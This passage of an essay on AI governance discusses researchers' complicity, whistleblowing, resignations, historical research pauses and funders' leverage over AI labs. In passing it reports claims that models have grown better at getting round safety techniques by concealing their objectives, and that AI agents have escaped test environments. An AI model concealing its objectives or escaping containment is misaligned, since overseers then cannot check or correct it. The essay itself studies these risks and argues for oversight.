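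Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so the result does not prove that joining made any of them worse. Members might have faced harder problems to begin with. But a later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. At the very least, membership was not evidence that a company was cleaner. The American association began requiring outside certification in the mid-2000s, almost twenty years after it adopted the programme.

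### Penalties, inspections and the law

The three programmes differed most clearly in what happened to members that broke their promises. All three followed a disaster and had sensible written aims, so neither factor explains why one failed. However, the industries also had different goals, and three cases cannot isolate a single cause.

| | Who checked | What a failing member could lose | Law behind the scheme | Result |
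|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOVALOP | Insurers and those claiming payment | Membership, which helped it win cargoes | Treaties from 1975 | Paid for spills until treaties took over |
| INPO | Visiting engineers | Cheap insurance and standing among its peers | A regulator able to close plants | Plants improved, with the regulator's help |
| Responsible Care, early years | Mostly the members themselves | Very little | General pollution law, separate from the programme | Members improved more slowly than non-members |
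| White House accord | Internal teams, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing specified | No federal safety law | Too early to tell |

The accord requires an outside auditor from the start, which is one important improvement on early Responsible Care. Like Responsible Care, however, it has no penalty, and the companies have great freedom to decide what the auditor examines. The accord could therefore grow stronger or weaker.

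The six companies could improve its chances without waiting for Congress. They could publish the name of each auditor and the questions it will answer, and pay auditors from a common fund so that no lab can dismiss one for an unwelcome report. They could also agree that any member who fails to fix a serious problem within, say, 60 days must tell the other members' boards and the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that insurers, cloud providers and large customers make supervision a condition of doing business. This would do for AI roughly what insurance premiums did for nuclear plants. A hospital choosing between two models could reasonably prefer the one whose developer has accepted a supervisor that can stop a release.

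These measures would bring the accord closer to INPO, but INPO had a federal regulator behind it from its first day. American labs have no such regulator, and the European Commission has barely begun to use its powers over them. A lab that signs the accord and then works to keep Congress from creating a regulator would be blocking the kind of support that made INPO's warnings effective. If it expects the public to rely on the accord, it should tell Congress which of the four layers it would accept as legal duties now, and what the penalty for neglecting them should be.

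## What individual researchers owe

A lab can't train a model without engineers and researchers, but it can usually manage without any particular one of them. It can fill one vacancy in a few months, even though its rivals could take years to replace the whole lab. A researcher who thinks the work is too dangerous may therefore decide that resigning would achieve nothing and that staying does no harm.

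Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that while no institution exists to assess the risks of AI, the responsibility for assessing them falls on other institutions and on individuals, including scientists, who can influence the discussion. This argument gives researchers a share of the responsibility but leaves open how much someone with very little influence has to do.

### Whether one researcher makes a difference

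In a 2005 article, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car for fun on a sunny Sunday. He thought climate change was a serious problem but could not find a moral principle that made the drive wrong, since no flood or heatwave depends on it. He concluded that people should work to get governments to act instead. A researcher who spends a month making training slightly more efficient could similarly argue that the dangerous model will arrive anyway, so they should campaign for regulation outside work.

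In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the current through a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together, the presses leave the victims in agony. No torturer has made anyone noticeably worse off, yet it would be absurd to conclude that none of them did wrong. Parfit's explanation is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. A researcher can deny that their work belongs to such a set, because lab staff also build things that people want, whereas torture serves only to harm. Parfit's explanation also doesn't show what good it would do for one torturer to stop if the other 999 carry on.

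Shelly Kagan (2011) tries to show that single acts matter, at least on average. If a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25, a shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of making the purchase that triggers the next order. That purchase leads to 25 deaths, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one death. Similarly, suppose a lab finishes its next model a month earlier for every 50 researchers it adds. A new recruit has a 1 in 50 chance of completing a group of 50, and so brings the model forward by about 14 hours on average.

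A delay of fourteen hours can matter if the stakes are high enough. If each month of delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by 0.01 percentage points, a month would be worth 800,000 expected lives, and the recruit's fourteen hours, about a fiftieth of a month, would be worth 16,000. If the recruit resigned at the start of a two-year project and the lab found an equally good replacement after three months, the resignation would achieve an eighth of that, or 2,000 expected lives. These figures are invented, and the delay could increase the risk if a less careful lab used the time to get ahead. Still, being replaceable reduces a person's effect but doesn't necessarily eliminate it.

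Julia Nefsky objects that there may be no sharp threshold of the kind Kagan needs, and that people sometimes have good reason to think they are nowhere near one. A lab with thousands of employees expects some to leave, and may release its model on the same day whether or not they do. In a 2017 article, Nefsky argues that people can help bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. An act helps if the result could still fail to happen partly because too few people acted that way. For example, no one drinking from a tank meant for thousands of thirsty people would miss a single pint of water. Adding a pint still helps as long as the tank may end up too empty, but not once it is full.

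This applies better to joint action than to resigning alone. A researcher who joins colleagues in demanding safer conditions helps as long as nobody knows whether enough people will join.

### Complicity

A person can also share the blame for a harm that would have happened without them. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. The firestorm was already burning when many of the crews dropped their bombs, and no single crew made much difference to the number of deaths. Kutz still holds every crew member accountable, even a navigator who hated the war, because each had a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group is doing together.

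A capabilities researcher, whose job is to make models more powerful, intends to help build the lab's next model as part of a joint project, and being replaceable is no defence. A safety researcher usually has this participatory intention too, since testing a model is part of getting it ready to sell. An academic who puts a better training method online has no joint project with the lab that later uses it, and so has no participatory intention, even if the method advances the lab's work more than any employee does.

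Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) can account for the academic because it treats complicity as a matter of degree. How complicit a person is depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, and how much the contribution mattered, including whether the person could still reverse it. Lepora and Goodin multiply these factors, so a person who could not have known about the wrong gets no blame for contributing to it. A person who shares the wrongdoer's purpose is more to blame.

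| | Knowledge of the danger | Contribution to a dangerous model | Can the person undo it? | Shares the aim of building it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities researcher | Good | Direct, but others could do the work | Only before release | Usually |
| Safety researcher | Very good | May reduce the danger, or make a risky release look acceptable | Partly, by warning people | Partly |
| Academic who publishes openly | Varies | Sometimes large, and available to careless developers too | No | Usually not |

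The capabilities researcher's work is the hardest to defend in most cases. The safety researcher's work makes people safer if test results change what the lab releases. If the lab only uses the results to reassure customers, the safety researcher may be doing more harm than a colleague on the capabilities team who is easier to replace. Academics have a strong reason to think before publishing, because nobody can recall a method once developers have copied it.

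A lab's employees are complicit only if the lab is doing something wrong. If a lab takes real care and would be replaced by a worse one, its employees may have done nothing wrong. Complicity can also be justified. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps in neighbouring countries, took control of them and diverted aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew that November, while other aid workers stayed because refugees would otherwise have died. Lepora and Goodin think an aid worker in such a camp can be complicit and still be right to stay. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher might rightly stay at a reckless lab, but would have to keep checking that they were actually doing good there.

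### Refusing a task and objecting inside the company

A researcher who objects to a lab's work has several options short of resigning, and others that go further.

| Option | Cost to the researcher | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | Less interesting work and less influence | Small, unless the skill is rare or colleagues refuse too |
| Internal dissent | Low at first, higher for those who persist | Large if a decision-maker listens, otherwise none |
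| Whistleblowing | Possibly a job, a career and legal fees | Large if there is specific evidence and someone can act on it |
| Resignation | Salary, unvested shares and access to information | Usually small, occasionally very large if public |
| Joint action | Low for each person in a large group | Large if the employer needs the group |

Refusing capabilities work may harm researchers less than they fear. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* guesses that a lab would sideline someone who refused, because firing them would create a martyr for safety. If that guess is right, the lab also loses little by letting the person refuse.

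Internal dissent can fail even when the dissenters are experts. Price recounts the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the Space Shuttle. Six months before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, Boisjoly warned managers in a memo that the rockets' rubber seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay, but they overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected angrily. *Challenger* exploded, killing all seven people on board.

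Boisjoly probably did all that an employee could reasonably do inside the company, but the engineers could only advise. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast this with a Toyota production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the factory and nobody may punish them for it. They also want a lab to record each objection before it decides. An outside supervisor would know who objected, but the public would not. The record would also name any executive who overrode a warning. Until labs adopt such a system, a worried researcher can send a written objection to the person who will make the decision and ask for a written answer.

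### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects some lab employees who blow the whistle. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Catastrophic risks are those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

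The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem. A pretraining researcher who posts a warning on social media would probably meet neither condition. More general employment laws may protect an employee who reports a suspected crime, but much of what worries researchers is legal.

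Federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud. This could protect a researcher at Google or Meta who reported that the company had told shareholders a danger was under control when its own tests showed otherwise. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers. In Europe, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and they also protect people who go public in some circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public. However, most of the leading labs' researchers work in the United States.

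A legal right not to be fired doesn't protect researchers from every penalty for speaking out. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public in 2024.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's decision to stay

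On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build frontier AI systems.

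Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He stayed in his job. The reporter Stanciuc infers from this that Hubinger accepts the argument that stopping would hand the lead to less worried companies.

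Two people with similar beliefs about the danger can reasonably make opposite decisions if they do different work. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so by staying he would have added to the danger he described. Hubinger's job is to reduce that danger, and if he left, Anthropic might have the same models and less safety research. This justifies staying only if the research affects what the company does. Hubinger has said that Anthropic is not clearly on track, so he has a reason to keep asking whether his research has that effect.

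Money and friendship can make it hard to answer that question honestly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that for many people, a company like Anthropic is the best place to steer AI in a good direction. His wife is co-founder and president of Anthropic, which he had recently joined. People with less at stake should check his argument, though these ties don't make it wrong. Researchers who stay can protect themselves a little by writing down in advance what would make them leave, telling someone outside the company, and living on much less than their salary.

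Coxon gave up money to leave Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. The sacrifice makes it less likely that his warning was a marketing stunt, but it is weaker evidence that the warning was correct. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, although he expected competition to eventually force it to cut corners.

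Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. Hubinger added to the effect by staying. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the warning became "vastly more explosive" when he endorsed it. Companies can dismiss someone who leaves as disgruntled, but it is harder to say that about the person in charge of the work. Four days after Coxon's announcement, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The timing suggests that public pressure may have helped, although Amodei had already called in July for tools to pace AI.

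Few resignations have this much effect. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks Coxon's warning spread so far because the summer's hacking incidents had already made the public nervous, whereas earlier warnings mostly stayed within the AI safety community. Lambert considers human extinction from AI too unlikely to be worth discussing and thinks life inside the labs distorts employees' judgement. Even someone who disagrees with him about the risk should accept his point about timing, which means that another researcher who resigned with the same warning could not count on an audience of 100 million.

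Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) two weeks after leaving the team and shortly before joining METR, an outside evaluator. He describes safety researchers as trapped between leaving, which lets less conscientious people replace them, and staying, which means taking part in enormous harm. A move like his lets researchers keep using their skills without contributing to the lab's products, and it provides some of the outside expertise that regulators lack.

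### The Pacing the Frontier statement

Coxon urged other lab researchers to consider whether to carry on with their work or "call for different conditions". In July 2026, more than a thousand had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It warns specifically that automated AI development, in which AI does the research that leads to better AI, could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It also warns that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

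*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a statement had 1,134 signatures on July 28. The count soon reached 1,171, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, later put it at about 1,337. The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety, so this was not a case of junior staff opposing their leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

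The request is cautious. As Stan notes, the signatories want the option to slow AI down later and do not ask anyone to slow down now. They also don't promise to do anything themselves. Most of them had their employers' approval and gave up very little by signing, so their signatures show less willingness to make sacrifices than Coxon's resignation does.

The statement still helped to make researchers' concern mutually known. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each signatory can now see that people at rival labs share the concern, and knows that those people can see it too. Private worries could not achieve this, and it is a modest step towards discharging a collectivisation duty. Schulman also wants the labs to start designing the mechanisms for coordinating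 before the government gets involved.

Employees can get much more than this by making demands of their own company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Although a lab can easily replace one researcher, it can't replace almost all of them. OpenAI's employees could have used the same threat to demand an outside supervisor with the power to stop a release.

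### Szilard and the fission papers

Scientists have sometimes gone further and withheld or stopped their own work. Physicists learned in early 1939 that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that physicists might have to keep such results out of the journals.

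In March, Joliot-Curie's group found that splitting uranium released extra neutrons and promptly published the result in *Nature*. Szilard and his colleagues at Columbia University had made similar measurements, but asked a journal to hold their papers while they and their friends tried to persuade physicists abroad to do the same. Several British physicists were willing. Joliot-Curie refused in April, partly because some of the American work had already reached the press, and the Americans published their papers too. On April 22, Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per split atom, which was too high but more than enough to suggest a chain reaction. Two days later, the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to their country's War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

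One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. Szilard asked competitors to give up credit for a major discovery and trust everyone else to keep quiet, and he had nothing to offer them in return.

By 1940, with Europe at war, American physicists had found a better method. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded the National Research Council, a scientific body in Washington, to set up a committee to review sensitive papers. Journal editors sent it their submissions on fission, and it asked authors to delay the dangerous ones. The journals recorded when each paper arrived, so authors could still show they had been first. In 1940, for example, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote a paper on how uranium might yield a new bomb material, but the paper was not published until 1946.

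Szilard also withheld his own work on graphite, which can slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Publishing the American results might have exposed the mistake, though historians also point to other reasons why Germany made little progress. Secrecy also had a drawback. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and urged Stalin to start a Soviet project.

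Breit's committee could advise on whether to publish physics papers because physicists published through a few journals whose editors agreed to cooperate. An AI academic can put a paper online the afternoon it is finished, and no comparable committee exists to advise on whether to do so. Companies already keep many of their training methods secret to protect their profits, but that secrecy can also hide evidence of danger. A committee for AI would need to hold back methods for building more dangerous models while quickly getting warnings about failures to other developers. Until there is one, an academic with a worrying result can show it to a few independent experts before releasing it.

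### Asilomar

In 1973 molecular biologists were learning to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how colleagues' concerns led to a letter in *Science* asking the national academies to study the possible hazards. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and other leading researchers published another letter, asking scientists to "voluntarily defer" some experiments until they could hold an international conference. These included putting new antibiotic resistance into bacteria and joining DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Nobody had been hurt, and Berg recognised that the pause might delay or end worthwhile research. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

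Scientists working with recombinant DNA met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After three days they agreed that most experiments could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. Low-risk work needed only good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They continued to defer the most dangerous experiments, such as those with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. These terms became the basis for official rules, beginning with the National Institutes of Health's guidelines.

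Asilomar shows that researchers can pause their work before a disaster and agree on terms for starting again. But the scientists there decided among themselves what the problem was. Sundaram reports that about 150 molecular biologists attended, along with a handful of lawyers, one bioethicist, and a few journalists who were effectively under embargo. Biological warfare and gene therapy were not on the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the organisers had defined the issue as a technical problem needing "a technical fix" and left out the purposes and possible abuses of the research. Some critics suspected that the scientists wanted to forestall stricter rules from outside.

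The public got involved anyway in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard University's plans for a recombinant DNA laboratory and imposed a temporary moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council appointed a panel of residents, most without scientific training, who spent months questioning experts and then recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. This is one case from an unusually well-educated city, but it undermines the excuse that such questions are too technical for ordinary people.

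### What corporate AI research lacks

Berg and his colleagues mostly ran their own university laboratories and could stop their own experiments. A researcher at OpenAI or Google can refuse to work on a training run, but someone else decides whether it continues. Biologists also had little money at stake in 1974, since the companies that would make fortunes from recombinant DNA barely existed. AI labs have investors who expect a return, and many of their researchers own shares.

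A biologist who broke the pause would have had trouble gaining much from it, because the normal reward came from publishing, which would have revealed the breach. An AI lab can profit from a secret training method for years. AI is also harder to contain. Biologists could specify air filters, sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria, whereas AI agents have already escaped from test environments that their developers thought were secure. The biologists also did not have to worry about competition law. Benton points out that AI companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability.

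AI researchers have a stronger case for pausing than the biologists did in one respect, because they can point to actual incidents as well as hypothetical hazards. Several also have more power than Berg had, since the chief executive and chief scientists who signed *Pacing the Frontier* can influence or decide what their companies train. The signatories asked a government for tools in 2026, whereas Berg's group named the experiments it thought too risky and stopped doing them. The signatories could publish a similar list of training runs and agent tests that they will defer until they have agreed on containment, and invite people outside the industry to help write the terms for resuming. Junior researchers can't make that decision for their companies, but they can ask the signatories why they haven't made it.

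## What funders owe

The researchers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work on training runs that other people pay for. Funders seldom choose what a lab trains, but they can attach conditions to the money it needs to rent computing power and hire staff. Funders who hope to profit from the risk also have a reason to help pay for reducing it. How much a funder can change depends on what it supplies and when it acts.

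### Five kinds of funder

| Funder | What it can change | When it has most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investor | Board seats, access to information, the company's charter | Before it pays for its shares |
| Public shareholder | Votes and the share price | At the listing, or when many shareholders act together |
| Cloud or chip supplier | Computing power, credit and delivery dates | When it signs a contract or releases an instalment |
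| Philanthropy | Which safety researchers and outside evaluators can afford to work | While a field or a lab is small |
| Public research agency | How universities do research | Before it awards a grant |

Funders have more influence early, because a lab that already has money has less reason to listen to them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a small non-profit, and Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. By December 2026 OpenAI was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation, $30 million would buy about 0.002% of the company.

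Someone who buys shares on a stock exchange usually buys them from another investor, so the lab receives no money and has no need to bargain with the buyer. Venture investors and suppliers negotiate with the lab directly.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The offering raised about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026), and seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

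In its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights two further warnings. The first is that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are, because they have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The second is that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages.

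Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so you can tell little about how worried Anthropic is from the number of pages it spends on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down. Still, nobody who bought the shares can say the company hid the possibility of a catastrophe.

Anthropic also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due within a year of September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity.

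Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital on this scale "bets on speed" and will keep the labs from slowing down. This overstates the pressure from shareholders, since Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause. The computing bills are a better reason for concern, because Anthropic has to keep earning enough to pay them even if its shareholders would tolerate a delay.

OpenAI has put off its own listing. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Altman ruled out 2026, citing the work needed on safety and alignment. He later said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion privately (Basu). The delay spares OpenAI the scrutiny of daily trading, but its private investors will want a return too. Companies also postpone listings for ordinary commercial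 reasons, so this is modest evidence of caution.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a way to grade a funder's involvement in harm. The political scientist John Ruggie drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are not legally binding, but they apply to all businesses, including investors, and cover harm that has not happened yet.

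- A company causes harm when its own conduct brings the harm about. It should stop, and help to repair the damage.
- It contributes when it helps or encourages someone else to do harm. It should end its contribution, help to repair the damage, and use any leverage it has to reduce the harm that remains.
- It is directly linked when it has done neither, but a business partner's harm is connected to its operations, products or services. It should use its leverage to prevent the harm, but does not have to repair it.

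If a lab's agents break into a hospital's computers, the lab causes the harm. An investor who pays the founders a bonus for beating a rival to market, whatever the safety tests find, may be contributing to the harm. A pension fund that just holds the lab's shares is normally only linked to it.

Leverage here means the ability to change the conduct of whoever causes the harm. A company with too little of it should try to build more, for example by joining other investors. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying. It should act sooner when the harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

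A funder that is at first only linked to a harm can come to contribute to it. In 2017 Ruggie criticised a group of large banks for suggesting that a bank would not normally contribute to harm by lending to a client. He argued that whether a bank contributes depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how it responded. By that standard, investors who read Anthropic's warning and asked no questions have a weaker claim to be merely linked. But the warning was very general, and an investor who learned that the lab had skipped a particular test would have a weaker claim than they do.

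### An investor with 1% of a lab

Anthropic's listing implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so 1% of the company is worth about $15 billion, but that stake gives an investor very little control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the public can buy only Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9% of the general vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with the other 50.1%, so the founders can outvote all Class A holders combined. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in its voting share, elects the other four.

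Funders with a small stake still have a duty to try. In 2012 campaigners complained about Norway's oil fund, which owned about 0.9% of POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker whose planned plant in India threatened to displace thousands of people. The fund's manager argued that guidelines from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, did not apply to minority shareholders. The Norwegian office that hears complaints under these guidelines, which use the same scale as the UN's, disagreed. In 2013 it found that the manager had breached them by refusing to cooperate and by having no adequate strategy for human rights risks other than child labour, though it could not impose a fine.

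An investor with 1% of Anthropic should ask the board who can stop a release and whether anyone ever has, publish the answer, and get other shareholders to ask too. Shareholders' votes occasionally matter, because the founders' share of the vote goes the same way as the public shareholders' vote when most of the founders cannot agree.

If the board ignores these questions for years, the investor may have to sell. But selling takes no money out of the company and may pass the shares to someone who never asks them. An investor who sells should publicly explain why, to at least warn others.

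### A supplier that a lab cannot replace

A cloud company may also be only linked to what a lab does with its computers, but it has far more leverage than a shareholder. If it supplies half of a lab's computing power and the lab would need a year to replace that capacity, a threat to suspend service would worry the lab more than a shareholder vote would.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, both in shares without general voting rights. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) points out that suppliers have contractual rights that these shares do not give them, though this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Some of the contracts release money in stages. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones.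 Google's further financing depends partly on revenue targets, and AMD's on the delivery and deployment of its chips.

All of these conditions reward growth. A supplier could add a safety condition to the next instalment, such as confirmation from an outside evaluator that the lab has fixed every serious problem found since the previous instalment. It should insist on this before signing, because a supplier that cuts off a customer without a contractual right to do so may have to pay damages.

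This power is also easy to abuse. Google has its own frontier lab and would gain customers if Anthropic had to stop. Elon Musk, another competitor, controls SpaceXAI, which from early 2027 can end its agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice. The contract should therefore state what justifies a suspension, and someone independent of both companies should decide whether those conditions have been met.

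Suppliers could also make it cheaper for a lab to stop training. Anthropic's commitments for the year from September 30 average about $5.9 billion a month. If it halted a training run, it could use some of the idle computers to serve customers, but it would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments. The three companies could agree to postpone those payments during any pause that an outside evaluator considered necessary. Postponement would cost them far less than cancelling the contracts, and the payments would no longer add to the pressure on Anthropic to keep training.

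### Investors who own the whole market

Large pension funds and index funds own small parts of almost every listed company. James Hawley and Andrew Williams call them universal owners in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). If one company pollutes a river, a universal owner may lose more on the fisheries and farms downstream than it earns from the polluter. By this argument, a universal owner with a stake in an AI lab should also count the damage the lab might do to everything else it owns.

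Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion and all the world's listed companies, including the lab, are worth $150 trillion. A safety rule would cut the lab's value by 10%, or $150 billion. It would also reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would halve the value of every company.

- Someone who owns only the lab gains from the rule if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 percentage points, because 20% of a half is 10%.
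- Someone who owns an equal slice of every company gains if it lowers the chance by more than 0.2 points, because 0.2% of $75 trillion is $150 billion.

The universal owner should therefore support many rules that the lab's founders would oppose for financial reasons. The calculation works less well for human extinction because no shareholder would be alive to collect on a bet against the market, so high share prices are poor evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely.

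Critics object that fund managers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose money they manage. A manager who runs both a technology fund and a general fund may not sacrifice one group of clients for the other. This does limit asset managers, but a pension trustee with a single diversified portfolio can protect the whole portfolio without sacrificing anyone. The trustee still cannot spend members' money on a moral cause that does nothing for their pensions.

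Short horizons are harder to overcome. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, a manager who ignores it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and will probably report better returns than a cautious colleague. Few managers keep their jobs long enough for the benefit of caution to show.

Anthropic's share structure also leaves universal owners with little voting power, and an index fund has to buy the companies in its index. Index providers can exclude a company, as S&P Dow Jones did from 2017 to 2023 when it kept new companies with several classes of share out of the S&P 500. Shareholders who press competing labs to slow down together may face claims under competition law. In 2024 Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shareholdings to reduce coal production.

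Universal owners can avoid most of these problems by lobbying for a law that binds every lab. Such a law would not depend on their votes in any company, and no fund would have to accept lower returns than its competitors.

### Philanthropies with stakes in labs

Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, was another early investor. Tallinn also finances AI safety research and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose safety index gave Anthropic one of its two highest grades. Outside experts set the grades, so Tallinn's stake in Anthropic does not show that the grades were wrong, but readers of the index should know about it.

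Donors have good reasons to hold stakes in AI labs. An early investor who worries about AI may influence a lab's charter, and any profit can pay for safety research that few others fund. But the conflict of interest grows with the value of the shares. If a foundation holds $10 billion of a lab's stock and pays an evaluator whose critical report lowers the share price by 5%, the foundation loses $500 million. The evaluator therefore has a reason to soften its criticism even if the foundation never asks it to.

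Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company has put 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. If a large part of this money goes to AI safety, the budgets of many people who check Anthropic could soon depend on its share price.

Donors who own shares in AI labs can reduce their conflict of interest by selling the shares as soon as they are allowed to, or by letting people with no stake in any lab choose the grants. At a minimum, they should publish their holdings beside each grant and give evaluators several years of funding at once, on terms that do not let the donor cancel after an unfavorable report. Refusing all money connected to the labs would avoid the conflict more fully, but it might leave some evaluators unable to work.

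### The NIH guidelines of 1976

Public agencies have sometimes used grants to regulate research. In June 1976, the year after the Asilomar conference, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, banned some experiments and generally limited cultures to ten litres. A university that broke them could lose its NIH funding.

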